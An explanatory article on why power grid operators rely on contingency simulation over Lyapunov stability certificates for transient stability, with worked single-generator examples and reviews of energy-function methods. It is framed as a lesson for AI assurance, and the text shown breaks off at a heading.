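# Why power grid operators chose simulation over stability certificates, and what it suggests for AI assurance

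## How grid operators check that a network survives a fault

A power grid carries electricity from generators to users over a network of lines and transformers. A transmission system operator, which may be a company or a public body, runs the high-voltage part. Faults such as lightning strikes, trees touching lines and transformer failures are routine. A fault can black out a country within seconds, so operators check in advance that the grid would survive the faults they expect.

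Grid operators can check whether a network survives a fault with a simulation or a stability certificate. In a simulation, a computer calculates moment by moment how a model of the grid responds to one fault, then moves to the next fault on a list. A certificate is a mathematical function whose properties prove that the model returns to normal from a whole set of disturbed states, without simulating the recovery. Researchers have offered certificates to grid operators since the 1960s, but operators have mostly stayed with simulation. Their reasons matter to the people who build and regulate AI systems, because they now face a similar choice between proving that a system is safe and testing it.

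### Staying in step

Large grids run on alternating current, and for more than a century most of it has come from synchronous generators. In such a machine a turbine turns a rotor, in effect a large magnet, inside fixed coils of wire. The speed of the rotor sets the frequency of the voltage in the coils, so every synchronous generator on a grid has to turn at the same electrical speed: 50 cycles a second in Europe, 60 in North America. (Wind farms, solar farms and batteries mostly connect through power electronics and have no rotor tied to the grid in this way. A later task-force paper, *Definition and Classification of Power System Stability Revisited*, extends the standard definitions to take in their effects.)

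The electrical network keeps the rotors in step, since no shaft connects them. *Definition and Classification of Power System Stability* (Kundur, Paserba and colleagues, 2004), written for a joint task force of two engineering bodies, the IEEE and CIGRE, describes how this works. If one generator runs a little fast, its rotor moves ahead of the others. The larger angle makes it carry more of the load, and the extra load slows it down. Past a certain angle, however, moving further ahead reduces the power the generator sends out, so there is less load to slow the rotor, and the generator falls out of step with the rest.

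A short circuit can push a machine that far. When something connects a line's conductors to each other or to the ground, the voltage nearby collapses, and a generator close to the fault can send out little or no power. Its turbine keeps driving the rotor, because steam and water valves need longer than a fraction of a second to close, and the surplus power speeds the rotor up. Meanwhile relays, which measure currents and voltages, detect the fault and open circuit breakers at both ends of the line, usually within about a tenth of a second on a high-voltage network. This clears the fault but takes the line out of service. The generator can send power again, but its rotor is now too far forward and turning too fast. Whether the grid pulls it back depends heavily on how long the fault lasted.

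Transient stability is the ability of a grid's generators to stay in step through a large disturbance such as a fault. When it fails, a single generator may drop out, or a group may break away and split the grid.

Kundur and colleagues call it "impractical and uneconomical" to build a grid that survives every possible failure, and explain that the industry instead picks a set of failures likely enough to matter. Engineers call such a failure a contingency. The usual set is the loss of any one element (a line, a transformer, a generator), with or without a short circuit first. Under this N-1 rule, a grid with N elements must keep working on any N−1 of them. The European Commission's *Commission Regulation (EU) 2017/1485* (2017) labels single losses "ordinary" contingencies. Operators also study some "exceptional" ones, in which several elements fail together from a common cause, such as two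 circuits that share a tower. They leave out a third class, "out-of-range" contingencies, which includes simultaneous failures with no common cause and losses of generation larger than the grid's reserves are sized to cover.

The rule gives likely and unlikely failures the same weight. Kundur and colleagues call this its main limitation, though they also credit the rule with providing high security for little study effort.

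### One generator, one fault

The physics fits on one line if a single generator feeds a grid so large that the grid's own frequency hardly moves. The rotor then follows the swing equation:

M · d²δ/dt² = Pm − Pmax · sin δ

Here t is time in seconds, and δ is the rotor angle in radians, which measures how far the rotor is ahead of the rest of the grid. Pm is the mechanical power that the turbine delivers. Pmax is the most electrical power that the generator can send through the network, and Pmax · sin δ is the power it sends at angle δ. M is the rotor's inertia. The equation is Newton's second law for a spinning body, with inertia times acceleration on the left and power in minus power out on the right. Engineers usually quote inertia as a constant H, the rotor's kinetic energy at normal speed divided by the generator's rated power. M = 2H/ω0, where ω0 is the grid's normal angular frequency.

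In this example, a generator has Pm = 0.8 and Pmax = 1.6, both in "per unit" (multiples of the rated power). H is 5 seconds and the grid runs at 50 Hz, so ω0 is about 314 radians per second and M is about 0.0318. The example leaves out damping, the friction-like effects that make swings die away. A fault right next to the generator cuts its output to zero, and when the fault clears, the network is the same as before.

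Before the fault, power in equals power out, so sin δ = 0.5 and the rotor sits at 30°. Power also balances at 150°, but that equilibrium is unstable. A rotor that drifts past 150° sends out less power than the turbine supplies, so it accelerates further from that angle.

*Energy Methods for Stability Analysis*, a set of university lecture slides by Birchfield, divides the event into pre-fault, faulted and post-fault stages, each with its own equations. A simulation program switches equations when the fault starts and again when it ends. During the fault, the right-hand side of the swing equation is a constant 0.8, which gives an acceleration of 0.8/0.0318, or about 25.1 radians per second squared. After 0.25 seconds, the rotor has reached 75° and is turning 6.28 radians per second faster than normal, an excess of about 2 percent.

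When the fault clears at 75°, the generator sends out 1.6 · sin 75°, or about 1.55. This is nearly twice what the turbine supplies, so the rotor decelerates, at 23.4 radians per second squared. The program treats this deceleration as constant for a short step, say 0.01 seconds, during which the excess speed falls from 6.28 to 6.05 radians per second and the angle grows by about 3.5°. The output is slightly different at the new angle, so the program calculates a new deceleration and takes another step. Commercial software uses more accurate formulas within each step, but the procedure is the same.

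The table gives the resulting angles for a fault of 0.25 seconds and for one that lasts 0.03 seconds longer.

| Time since the fault began | Rotor angle, 0.25 s fault | Rotor angle, 0.28 s fault |
|---|---|---|
| 0.25 s | 75° | 75° |
| 0.30 s | 91° | 94° |
| 0.40 s | 113° | 125° |
| 0.50 s | 123° | 147° |
| 0.60 s | 123° | 168° |
| 0.70 s | 113° | 197° |

After the shorter fault, the rotor angle peaks at about 124° and comes back. The model has no damping, so the rotor keeps swinging back and forth forever, whereas a real machine would settle. After the longer fault, the rotor passes 150° a little over half a second into the event, still turning about 3.5 radians per second too fast. Nothing pulls it back after that, and the generator falls out of step with the grid.

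Somewhere between the two lies the critical clearing time, the longest that the fault may last. Running the program again at 0.26 seconds (the generator survives) and at 0.27 (it does not) narrows the gap, and more runs would narrow it further. For this machine 0.25 seconds is cutting it fine, but it is also a slow clearance by the standards of a modern network. A fault that long usually means that a breaker has stuck and the backup protection has had to act. Birchfield works a similar example in which the fault moves the rotor only from 23.95° to 28.44°. (The slide gives its length as three seconds; the arithmetic fits three cycles, or 0.05 seconds.)

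### A contingency study, start to finish

A national grid has hundreds of generators, each with its own controls, so the single equation becomes a system of thousands of equations. The steps stay much the same, and *Dynamic Security Assessment (DSA)* (2017), guidance from ENTSO-E, the association of European transmission operators, describes them in some detail.

A study starts from an operating point, which describes which generators are running and at what output, how much demand there is, and which lines are out for maintenance. For current conditions, the operating point comes from the state estimator, a program that fits the available measurements into one consistent picture of the grid. For tomorrow or next year, it comes from forecasts. ENTSO-E calls preparing the operating point "very insidious", because careless preparation starts the simulation from incorrect conditions and leads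 to wrong results. The software therefore has to check for bad data and for machines in physically impossible conditions.

Next, engineers attach a model to each piece of equipment, such as turbines, voltage regulators, stabilizers that damp swings, and relays that shed load when frequency falls. For transient stability studies, ENTSO-E describes using a detailed model of the operator's own region or country, a reasonably detailed model of the neighboring area, and a much reduced model of everything beyond.

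In principle, a simulation can represent controls and protection "as they are", which *Time-domain simulation for transient stability analysis*, a book chapter on the method, gives as a reason for the method's accuracy. In practice, according to ENTSO-E, programs include a few simplified protection devices, such as the one that disconnects a generator after it loses step, and usually leave out the rest. The engineer writes the expected behavior of the missing devices into the simulated event by hand, specifying which breakers open and after what delay. A simulation set up this way cannot show that a relay would have acted differently.

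Next comes the contingency list, which sets out the faults to simulate. Some are faults that engineers know from experience to be dangerous. The software can derive others from simpler calculations, and a control-room operator can add one on the spot to see what would happen. Each entry specifies the type of fault, its location, how long it lasts and which equipment trips afterwards. According to the PJM manual reproduced in PS-Wiki's *Transient Stability Assessment*, PJM, which runs a large grid in the eastern United States, simulates a selection of two kinds of fault: three-phase short circuits that the protection clears on time, and single-phase short circuits that it clears late. Three-phase faults are the most severe kind, and the late clearing makes up for single-phase faults being milder.

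The program now integrates the equations for each entry, as it did for the single generator. Kundur and colleagues say the period of interest is usually 3 to 5 seconds after the disturbance, or 10 to 20 seconds for very large systems in which whole regions swing against each other. Deciding when to stop is hard because a grid can survive the first swing and lose step on a later one, and ENTSO-E warns that an apparently steady state can hide a slow instability. Its checklist for deciding whether a run is finished covers the final voltage and frequency, whether any variable is still drifting, and whether any control device is stuck at its limit.

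A run passes or fails depending on whether the generators stayed in step, whether voltages, frequency and flows kept within bounds during and after the swings, whether any protection operated when it should not have, and whether the network split or any part of it lost power. PJM also tests damping, flagging generators of 10 MVA or more whose swings die away too slowly (below 3 percent damping). Control-room software has to reduce these results to a simple verdict, because no stability expert is on hand and there is no time to read the curves. According to ENTSO-E, a single simulation can produce hundreds of megabytes of data, and a long list of faults run from several starting points can produce terabytes.

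Operators often want a limit more than a pass-or-fail result. The engineers then change one quantity, such as the length of the fault or the power flowing down a corridor between two regions, and repeat the runs, as with 0.26 and 0.27 seconds above. At ERCOT, which runs most of the Texas grid, limits on corridor flow are called generic transmission constraints. Madam (2025), in *Online Stability Assessment at ERCOT*, reports that most of them come from offline simulation. Engineers calculate limits for various combinations of lines out of service and store them in a table. Software in the control room looks up the limit that matches the current state of the network, and the dispatch program keeps the flow below it. This costs money because the limits can be lower than what the wires could physically carry, and the major ones lead to heavy curtailment of wind and solar power.

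### Next year, tomorrow, and the next five minutes

Operators run these studies on different timescales. Long-term studies, done a year or more ahead, inform decisions about new lines, protection and the technical requirements for new power plants. They also produce critical clearing times, which engineers can compare with how fast the protection acts. Day-ahead studies check the next day's planned outages and generation schedule while there is still time to change them. Control-room assessments start from the grid's current state.

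How much stability assessment a European operator must do depends on which limit its network reaches first. If lines overload or voltages go out of range well before any generator risks losing step, the long-term stability studies are enough. If a planned outage brings the network close to its stability limit, the operator must repeat the assessment a day ahead. If stability is the tighter limit even with the network intact, the operator must assess it in every phase of operational planning and again after each significant change.

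Most of what control rooms call contingency analysis is a static calculation. The program removes one element from the model, solves for the resulting steady flows, and checks for overloads and bad voltages. It does not simulate changes over time, such as rotor swings. *Transmission Operator Workflows for Real-Time Reliability Studies* (Anderson, Kincic and colleagues, 2024) gives an example from a training model in which one of three parallel lines is out of service and the other two each carry about 70 percent of their limit. An operator can see without a computer that losing a second line would load the third to about 140 percent of its limit. The program calculates that the third line would be 34.8 percent over its limit.

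Static analysis takes little computation, so operators do a lot of it. The European Commission requires it at least every 15 minutes. The American standard requires it every 30 minutes, and Anderson and colleagues report that most utilities run it every five minutes. One pass over a territory the size of the western North American grid can cover more than 9,000 contingencies.

The static calculation compares the grid's steady states before and after a fault and assumes that the grid gets from one to the other. Anderson and colleagues point out that it may not, because losing a large generator or an important line between regions can set off swings that split the system before it reaches the second steady state. Only a dynamic study can catch this, and they find dynamic tools far less common in control rooms because the tools are complex, need accurate models and often need high-performance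 computers. ERCOT, one of the operators that have them, has assessed voltage stability online since 2004 and added a transient stability tool, TSAT, in November 2024. The online assessments run every ten minutes, though Madam notes that TSAT so far sets only some of the corridor limits. TSAT is also built around a simulator, and the vendor's product page, Powertech Labs' *TSAT Transient Security Assessment Tool*, describes a time-domain simulation engine that is the same in offline and online use.

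### What a pass shows

If every contingency on the list passes, the operator knows that none of them breaks the grid in this model from this operating point, but this does not prove anything about cases that nobody simulated.

Engineers draw conclusions about similar cases from the ones they simulated, and mostly they are right to. If the single generator survives a fault lasting 0.25 seconds, they will assume it survives one lasting 0.20 seconds, and for that model the assumption is correct. For a grid with hundreds of interacting machines, the same assumption is a judgment that the simulation does not guarantee. Engineers can't rely even on judgment for cases much less like those they simulated. For example, 9,000 contingencies form about 40 million pairs, and an operator who simulates one failure at a time has checked almost none of them.

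The operating point assumed in a study also becomes outdated. A limit from an offline study holds for the outages the engineers assumed, so they have to redo the study when several lines fail unexpectedly. Madam lists avoiding this as a benefit of online assessment. ERCOT's network model also changes every week, and Madam lists keeping the dynamic data consistent with it as a difficulty.

On April 28, 2025, continental Spain and Portugal lost all power. According to ENTSO-E's *Expert Panel Final Report* (2026), generators producing 355 megawatts disconnected in Granada at 12:32:57. Another 727 megawatts disconnected in Badajoz 19 seconds later, and 928 more across five provinces one second after that. Voltage rose with each loss, and the rising voltage disconnected more generators. By 12:33:19 the peninsula was losing synchronism with the rest of Europe, and two seconds later its alternating-current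 links to France and Morocco were disconnected. Excess voltage drove this sequence, and the loss of synchronism came at the end. Excess voltage had never before caused a blackout in Europe, although Kundur and colleagues had noted in 2004 that this kind of instability was possible and had occurred on at least one system.

Red Eléctrica (2025), the Spanish grid operator and so an interested party, attributed the blackout to cumulative circumstances that "far exceeded the N-1 safety criterion". If so, the event was outside what a standard contingency study covers, and a study that morning could have correctly found no problems without showing that the grid would survive the event. The simulated grid may also have differed from the real one. The panel found that many generators had protection settings that diverged from the requirements or did not suit the needs of the system. A simulation that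 assumed the required settings could have kept generators connected that in reality disconnected, and so could have passed a case that the real grid would have failed.

A stability certificate identifies a set of states from which a model of the grid provably recovers. It therefore covers every disturbance that leaves the grid in that set, including those nobody thought to list. The proof still applies only to the model, and a grid outside the set may be safe even though the certificate doesn't prove it.

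## What a Lyapunov certificate proves

The proof behind such a set resembles an argument about a marble in a bowl. Friction takes energy from the marble and nothing adds any. If the marble starts with too little energy to reach the rim, we know without calculating its path that it will stay in the bowl and come to rest at the bottom. In 1892 the Russian mathematician Aleksandr Lyapunov turned this reasoning into a general method for proving stability without solving the equations of motion.

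### Lyapunov's conditions

The method needs a function V that assigns a number to every state of the system. For a single generator, the state is the rotor's angle and speed. V has to meet two conditions around the equilibrium where the system should settle:

1. V is zero at the equilibrium and positive at every other state nearby.
2. V never increases as the system moves.

If the system starts at a state where V is 0.5, it can never reach a state where V is 0.6, because V would have to increase on the way. The states where V equals 0.6 are called a level set. If they form a closed boundary around the equilibrium, the system can't get out.

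The points where V is below a low limit form a small closed region around the equilibrium, and raising the limit enlarges the region. It can break open only where V is flat, as at a pass between two valleys. The energy functions that engineers use on grids are flat only at equilibria, so the region stays closed as it grows until its edge touches another equilibrium. The value of V at that point sets the size of the largest region that this argument can certify.

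Proving that the system also settles requires V to fall whenever the system is moving. V then keeps falling until the motion dies out, which can happen only at an equilibrium. If the region contains no other equilibrium, the system must end up at the intended one.

Lyapunov's conditions are sufficient but not necessary, so a system that starts outside the certified region may still recover. The conditions also give no procedure for finding V, which Willems and Willems (1970), in *The Application of Lyapunov Methods to the Computation of Transient Stability Regions*, call the main difficulty of the method. They note that energy is the natural candidate, but that the energy of some stable systems is not a suitable Lyapunov function.

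A test is sound if everything it passes as safe is safe in the model. A test that meets Lyapunov's conditions is sound by construction.

### The single generator again

For the generator in the earlier example, the energy function is:

V = ½Mω² − Pm(δ − δs) − Pmax(cos δ − cos δs)

Here ω is the rotor's excess speed in radians per second, and δs is the stable angle, 30°. The first term is kinetic energy. The other two make up the potential energy, which is lowest at 30° and peaks at 150°, the unstable equilibrium.

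The time derivative of V is ω · (M · dω/dt − Pm + Pmax · sin δ). By the swing equation, the part in parentheses is zero once the fault has cleared, so V stays constant. In this undamped model, a rotor inside the certified region swings forever without escaping. Adding a damping power Dω to the model makes the derivative −Dω², and the rotor then settles at 30°.

The rotor has to pass 150° to escape. The minimum energy it needs to get there is the potential energy at 150°, since it can arrive with zero speed. The angle from 30° to 150° is 2.094 radians, so this critical energy is −0.8 × 2.094 + 1.6 × 1.732, or about 1.096.

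During the fault, the generator can't send out power, so everything the turbine supplies speeds up the rotor, giving it kinetic energy Pm(δ − δs). This cancels the second term of V and leaves V = Pmax(cos δs − cos δ). Setting V to 1.096 gives cos δ = 0.181, so the fault must clear before the rotor reaches about 79.6°. At a constant acceleration of 25.1 radians per second squared, the rotor gets there in about 0.262 seconds.

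Repeated simulation put the critical clearing time between 0.26 and 0.27 seconds. The energy calculation gives this time directly, without simulating the swing after the fault. The table shows the energy for several fault durations.

| Length of fault | Angle at clearing | Energy at clearing | Margin, as a share of critical energy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 s | 37.2° | 0.111 | 90% |
| 0.20 s | 58.8° | 0.557 | 49% |
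| 0.25 s | 75.0° | 0.972 | 11% |
| 0.26 s | 78.7° | 1.071 | 2% |
| 0.27 s | 82.5° | 1.176 | −7% |
| 0.28 s | 86.4° | 1.287 | −17% |

The last column is the energy margin, which is the critical energy minus the energy at clearing. A simulation that checks only whether the generator stays in step gives the same result for faults of 0.10 and 0.26 seconds, while the margin shows that the longer fault has used almost all of the critical energy. The margin doesn't shrink in proportion to fault length. A fault of 0.20 seconds is about three quarters of the critical length but uses only half of the critical energy.

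The result also covers states unrelated to this fault. A rotor at 100° that is turning 3 radians per second too fast has an energy of about 0.83, which is below the critical value, so it stays in step no matter what put it there. But V contains Pmax, which depends on the network, so if clearing a fault removes a line, the engineer needs a new V for the network that remains. Low energy alone also isn't enough, because the certificate applies only to the connected region around 30°. A rotor that has slipped a full turn to 390° has an energy of −5.03, far below the critical value, but it has already lost step.

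Engineers had a graphical version of this calculation, the equal area criterion, by the 1930s and 1940s, according to *Extended Equal Area Criterion Revisited* (2021). They plotted mechanical and electrical power against rotor angle. The area between the curves while the rotor speeds up is the energy it gains. The area while it slows down, measured up to the unstable angle, is the energy the network can absorb. In the example, both areas are 0.692 at the critical clearing angle.

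### Proof, shortcut and index

For one generator, the energy calculation takes less work than a simulation, measures the distance to instability, and proves that the model recovers. On a large grid, a method may do one of these without the others. Engineers still call any method a "direct method" if it compares energy with a critical value instead of simulating the period after the fault, whether or not it proves anything.

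A certificate proves that the model recovers from every state in some set. A fast approximation estimates a simulation's result, and it can mistake an unstable case for a stable one. A stability index measures how close a case is to instability, and it can come from a certificate, an approximation or a simulation. For example, *A transient stability assessment method using post-fault trajectories* describes an index that needs only one simulation and varies linearly near the point of instability. Such an index can rank a list of faults by severity, but it proves nothing about faults outside the list.

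### Choosing the critical energy on a large grid

Researchers studied energy arguments for whole grids in the 1940s and 1950s. In 1989, Pai and Sauer looked back on nearly four decades of such research in *Stability Analysis of Power Systems by Lyapunov's Direct Method*. Two papers in the same February 1966 journal issue, one by Gless and one by El-Abiad and Nagappan, applied Lyapunov's method to grids. The method was attractive because it was fast. Varaiya, Wu and Chen explain in *Direct methods for transient stability analysis of power systems* (1985) that computers of the time were too slow at simulating large grids for operators to use simulation in the control room.

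A direct method still simulates the fault, which lasts a fraction of a second, but skips the seconds of swinging that follow. *Direct Methods for Stability Analysis*, a chapter of Hsiao-Dong Chiang's textbook on these methods, says simulation is slow because it has to compute this swinging.

In the simplest model of a grid, each generator is a constant voltage behind a fixed reactance, and the lines have no resistance. The energy function then extends naturally:

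V = ½ Σ Mᵢωᵢ² − Σ Pᵢ(δᵢ − δᵢˢ) − Σ Cᵢⱼ [cos(δᵢ − δⱼ) − cos(δᵢˢ − δⱼˢ)]

The first two sums run over the generators and the third over every pair of them. Pᵢ is generator i's mechanical power minus the load at its own terminals, δᵢˢ is its stable angle, and Cᵢⱼ is the most power that the network can carry between generators i and j. (Real lines have losses, and no exact energy function of a general form exists for a network that has them.)

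The potential energy now forms a landscape with many dimensions. The stable equilibrium lies at the bottom of a valley with many passes out of it. Each pass is an unstable equilibrium and corresponds to one way the generators can split into two groups that lose step with each other. *Transient Stability Analysis of Electric Power Systems via Lur'e type Lyapunov Function* (Kakimoto, Ohsawa and Hayashi, 1977) gives the maximum number of such splits for n generators as 2ⁿ⁻¹ − 1, which is 511 for 10 generators and more than 500 trillion for 50.

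With only one generator, the critical energy was the energy at 150°. On a large grid, someone has to choose which pass sets the critical energy. *A Direct Method for the Transient Stability Analysis of Transmission Switching Events* (2018) describes this choice and the construction of V as the most challenging part of a direct method. *Power System Electromagnetic Transient Stability* (2025) still gives the difficulty of finding the unstable equilibria as the reason direct methods have not spread further.

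### The closest unstable equilibrium point

The safest choice is the lowest pass, which engineers call the closest unstable equilibrium point, meaning closest in energy, not distance. A grid with less energy than the lowest pass can't leave the valley in any direction. *Analytical solution to swing equations in power grids* (2019) states that every motion that starts in the valley below this energy converges to the stable equilibrium, as long as that region contains no other equilibrium.

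This method is sound if V is an exact energy function for the model and the engineer has found the lowest pass. It is also the method closest to what people usually mean by a certificate, because one calculation produces a set that applies to every fault that leaves the same post-fault network.

A fault often pushes the grid toward a pass other than the lowest one. Kakimoto and colleagues tested the method on seven faults in a four-generator system, and it underestimated the critical clearing time for all seven. In the worst case, it gave 0.41 seconds when the true value was 0.54. The lowest pass in that case corresponded to generator 3 losing step, but the fault made generator 2 lose step. Using the pass for generator 2 raised the estimate to 0.52.

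They also showed that energy above the critical value is weak evidence that a system will leave the valley. In a simulated three-generator system, one starting state had an energy of 5.03, enough to cross either of two ridges, but the system was still in the valley after three oscillations. Another starting state had less energy, 4.27, but crossed a ridge after two oscillations because it swung in a different direction.

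### The potential energy boundary surface

The same work by Kakimoto and colleagues led to a method that takes direction into account and doesn't need to find any pass. A ridge runs through each pass and crosses the contour lines of potential energy at right angles. The forces on the rotors also act at right angles to the contour lines, so once the system is over the ridge, these forces push it further away. Together, the ridges form the potential energy boundary surface.

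To use it, the engineer simulates the fault as if it never cleared and tracks the potential energy that the post-fault network would have at each set of angles. This energy rises until the system crosses the ridge, then falls. The engineer takes the first peak as the critical energy. The estimated critical clearing time is the moment when the total energy, kinetic plus potential, first reached that value.

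The method is fast but not sound. The simulated fault may cross the ridge at a high point when there is a lower pass to one side. When the real fault clears, the forces on the rotors change, and the system can turn toward the lower pass and escape with less energy than the method requires. Chiang, Wu and Varaiya (1994), in *A BCU Method for Direct Analysis of Power System Transient Stability*, report large errors of this kind from a detailed network model. For one fault, the method gave a critical clearing time of 0.13 seconds when the true value was 0.08. For another, it gave 0.16 seconds when the true value was 0.085, so an operator who relied on it would think the protection had almost twice as long to clear the fault as it did.

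With one generator, the ridge is the single point at 150°, so none of this can happen and the answer is exact. For larger systems, Chiang's chapter *Foundations of the Potential Energy Boundary Surface Method* describes the original derivation as heuristic and gives conditions under which the method provides a good local approximation.

### The controlling unstable equilibrium point

Engineers could avoid both problems if they knew which pass a particular fault leads to, known as the controlling unstable equilibrium point. During the 1970s researchers described this point in several ways, such as the pass nearest to the fault's path or the one in the same direction. Athay, Podmore and Virmani (1979) built a usable method on this idea in *A Practical Method for the Direct Analysis of Transient Stability*, with an approximate allowance for network losses. They tested it on systems of 10 and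 20 generators, and its critical clearing times for the first swing agreed very closely with simulation.

That was good evidence, but not a proof. In *Foundations of direct methods for power system transient stability analysis*, Chiang, Wu and Varaiya (1987) observed that researchers had derived the methods largely from heuristics and simulations, and they set out to supply a theory.

Besides never increasing, an energy function V must fall during any motion, except perhaps at isolated instants, and any motion along which V stays bounded must itself stay bounded. If a model has such a function, every state on the edge of its stability region drifts toward some unstable equilibrium that is also on the edge, so sustained oscillation and chaos are impossible there. The edge therefore consists of separate pieces, each made up of the states that drift toward one particular unstable equilibrium.

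The controlling unstable equilibrium is defined exactly as the one belonging to whichever of these pieces the system would cross on leaving the stability region if the fault never cleared. Chiang and colleagues prove that the level set of V through this equilibrium lies on the inner side of that piece and touches it only at the equilibrium. So the fault has to push the system through the level set before it can push it out of the stability region. If the fault clears while the energy is below the critical value, the system recovers.

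The test is therefore sound if V is an exact energy function for the model, the system starts inside the level set, and the engineer has found the right point. With the wrong point, it can call an unstable system stable or a stable one unstable. The test is also less conservative than one that uses the lowest pass.

In exchange, the engineer gives up the most attractive property of a certificate. The level set through the controlling point may reach past lower passes in other directions, where it contains states that don't recover. The guarantee holds only along the path of the fault under study, so the engineer has to repeat the calculation for each fault and needs a contingency list again. (*Lyapunov Functions Family Approach to Transient Stability Assessment* and similar later work looks for a better trade by replacing the single energy function with a family of functions.)

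### The BCU method

The controlling point is hard to find because the obvious way, finding where the fault pushes the full model out of its stability region, usually takes the kind of simulation that direct methods are meant to avoid. In the early 1990s, Chiang and colleagues proposed the BCU method ("boundary of stability region based controlling unstable equilibrium point") to get around this.

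BCU replaces the full model with an artificial, reduced model that contains only the angles. The rotors have no inertia, and each angle changes at a rate equal to its imbalance of power. For the single generator, the equation is dδ/dt = Pm − Pmax · sin δ. A real rotor swings through the valley and up the other side, but in the reduced model the angle only slides downhill. Both models have equilibria at 30° and 150°, and 150° is on the edge of the stability region in both. BCU relies on the same correspondence holding for a large grid.

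The method has four steps:

1. Simulate the fault, and find the angles at which the potential energy of the post-fault network reaches its first peak. This is approximately where the fault crosses the edge of the reduced model's stability region.
2. Starting from those angles, run the reduced model for the post-fault network. The angles slide along the ridge toward a pass. Stop when the total imbalance of power reaches its first minimum.
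3. Use the result as a first guess, and solve for the nearby angles at which the imbalance is exactly zero.
4. Take these angles, with all excess speeds at zero, as the controlling point of the full model. The energy there is the critical energy.

The first step alone is essentially the boundary surface method. The next two steps correct that method's main fault by moving from the point where the simulation happened to cross the ridge to the pass.

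BCU is sound only if the reduced model leads to the right point and V is an exact energy function. Chiang and colleagues prove that the unstable equilibria on the edges of the two models' stability regions correspond if network losses are small enough and a "one-parameter transversality condition" holds. This condition covers a series of intermediate models that gradually turn the reduced model into the full one. In each, the surfaces of states that drift toward and away from the unstable equilibria must cross rather than merely touch. They describe transversality as difficult to check even for a single model. *Assessment of direct methods in power system transient stability analysis*, a Virginia Tech thesis, points out that BCU can misjudge stability over several swings when the one-parameter condition fails.

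On a test system with 50 generators, BCU's critical clearing times were slightly too short for every fault but one. For that fault it gave 0.59 seconds, while simulation gave 0.51. BCU had found the correct controlling point, but the energy function was wrong. To allow for losses, Chiang and colleagues had used an approximate function that assumes the angles move in a straight line during the fault, and this assumption failed because a whole group of generators swung out together. The theorem was sound, but the answer was unsafe because one of the theorem's premises was false, and it took a simulation to reveal this.

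Vittal and Fouad of Iowa State University reported their own trials in the discussion printed with the paper. They ran nearly sixty cases on systems of up to 161 generators and needed several modifications to make the method work on heavily loaded networks. The second step sometimes ended far from the correct point, in one case giving a generator angle of 34° when the solution was 90°. They still found the result a very good starting point for a robust equation solver. Chiang and colleagues replied that their theory had never guaranteed an endpoint close to the solution.

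### One equivalent machine

The extended equal area criterion (EEAC) avoids the landscape by reducing the grid back to a single generator. Researchers at the University of Liège developed it in the late 1980s. It starts from the observation that when a grid loses synchronism, its generators first split into a critical group that runs ahead and the rest.

For each group, the method calculates an average angle in which heavier rotors count for more. The difference between the two averages becomes the angle δ of one imaginary machine. If the groups have total inertias Mc and Mn, the imaginary machine has inertia M = McMn/(Mc + Mn), and it obeys the ordinary swing equation with:

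Pm = (Mn × mechanical power of the critical group − Mc × mechanical power of the rest)/(Mc + Mn)

The same formula with electrical power gives its output. So far this is only a change of variables. The shortcut is to assume that every generator in a group stays at the group's average angle, or at a fixed distance from it. The output then becomes a constant plus a sine curve, as in the one-generator example. The equal area criterion gives the critical clearing angle, and a short formula converts that angle into a time.

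Nobody knows in advance which generators belong to the critical group, so the method tries many candidates and keeps the one with the shortest critical clearing time. In a large test on the French grid, it needed to try about 230 candidate groups per fault on average (Xue, Wehenkel and colleagues, 1992, also titled *Extended Equal Area Criterion Revisited*).

Xue and colleagues describe EEAC's stability conditions as both sufficient and necessary, which is true only for the equivalent machine. For that machine, EEAC is better than a certificate because it passes every safe case and no unsafe ones. It is not sound for the full model, because the generators in a real group may not stay together. In one French case, four generators started to accelerate together, but clearing the fault removed a double line and left two of them much closer to local load. Those two swung back while the other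 two continued to pull away. The average angle did not show the split, and EEAC gave a critical clearing time of 0.34 seconds when the true value was 0.25 seconds.

The case for trusting EEAC is therefore empirical, and fairly strong. Of 978 simulated cases, 79 had errors larger than 10 percent. Xue and colleagues added checks for the causes they had identified, such as a splitting group. These checks caught 58 of the 79 but also raised 46 false alarms. The 21 they missed were all on the cautious side, by 10 to 14 percent. The errors were measured against a simulator that used the same simple generator models, so they include the errors from collapsing the grid to one machine and from the short formula for time, but not the error from simplifying the generators.

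The 2021 study instead compared EEAC with simulations of detailed generators and their controls on a French network of more than 400 machines. The simplest version of EEAC mostly erred on the cautious side. More elaborate versions that updated the angles within each group had larger errors on average, because they followed the simple generator model more closely and that model differed from the detailed one. RTE, the French grid operator, describes EEAC's output as an approximation of the critical clearing time that a full simulation would give.

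## Conservatism and the safe cases a certificate rejects

Researchers who work on certificates often say that these methods reject too many safe cases. Yang, Liu and colleagues (2021), in *Approaching the Stability Boundary of a Power System*, write that energy-based estimates are often too conservative and that this harms economic benefits. Han, Xu and Zhang (2025), in *A New Neural Network Paradigm for Scalable and Generalizable Stability Analysis*, call the results of classical energy functions "overly conservative". This conservatism partly explains why operators stayed with simulation, but the explanation fits some certificate methods much better than others.

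### Conservatism, model error and safety margins

A test is conservative to the extent that it rejects cases that are safe in the model. It is sound if it never passes an unsafe case, so a test that rejected every case would be sound but useless. Engineers measure conservatism either as the share of safe cases a test rejects or as the amount by which it underestimates the critical clearing time.

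The same method can reject some safe cases and pass some unsafe ones. Kyesswa, Çakmak and colleagues (2023), in *A two-stage parallel hybrid method for power system dynamic security assessment*, compared a boundary surface method with simulation for 18 faults on a small test network. The method underestimated the critical clearing time for 17 of them, by up to 21 percent. For the other fault, it gave 0.313 seconds when the simulated value was 0.308, so it would have passed some unsafe cases.

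Model error is a separate problem. In *Toward Simulation-free Estimation of Critical Clearing Time*, Vu, Al Araifi and colleagues (2015) calculated a guaranteed minimum for the critical clearing time without any simulation, even of the fault. For one fault on a three-generator network, the guaranteed minimum was 0.1175 seconds. Simulation gave a critical clearing time of 0.25 seconds with the swing equation and 0.18 seconds with a more detailed model that included the generators' controls.

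Conservatism accounts for the gap between the certified time of 0.1175 seconds and the simple model's limit of 0.25 seconds, and model error accounts for the gap between that limit and the detailed model's 0.18 seconds. Model error affects simulation just as much. An engineer who simulated the simple model would accept a 0.20-second fault that makes the detailed model unstable. The certified time was safe in both models because the conservatism was larger than the model error, but that was luck, since nothing in the method links the sizes of the two gaps.

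A certificate's conservatism also differs from a deliberate safety margin. If the critical clearing time is 0.26 seconds and an operator requires the protection to act within 0.20 seconds, everyone involved knows the margin is 0.06 seconds and can change it. A certificate's conservatism varies from case to case, and an engineer usually can't measure it without running the simulation that the certificate was meant to replace.

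### Why safe cases fail

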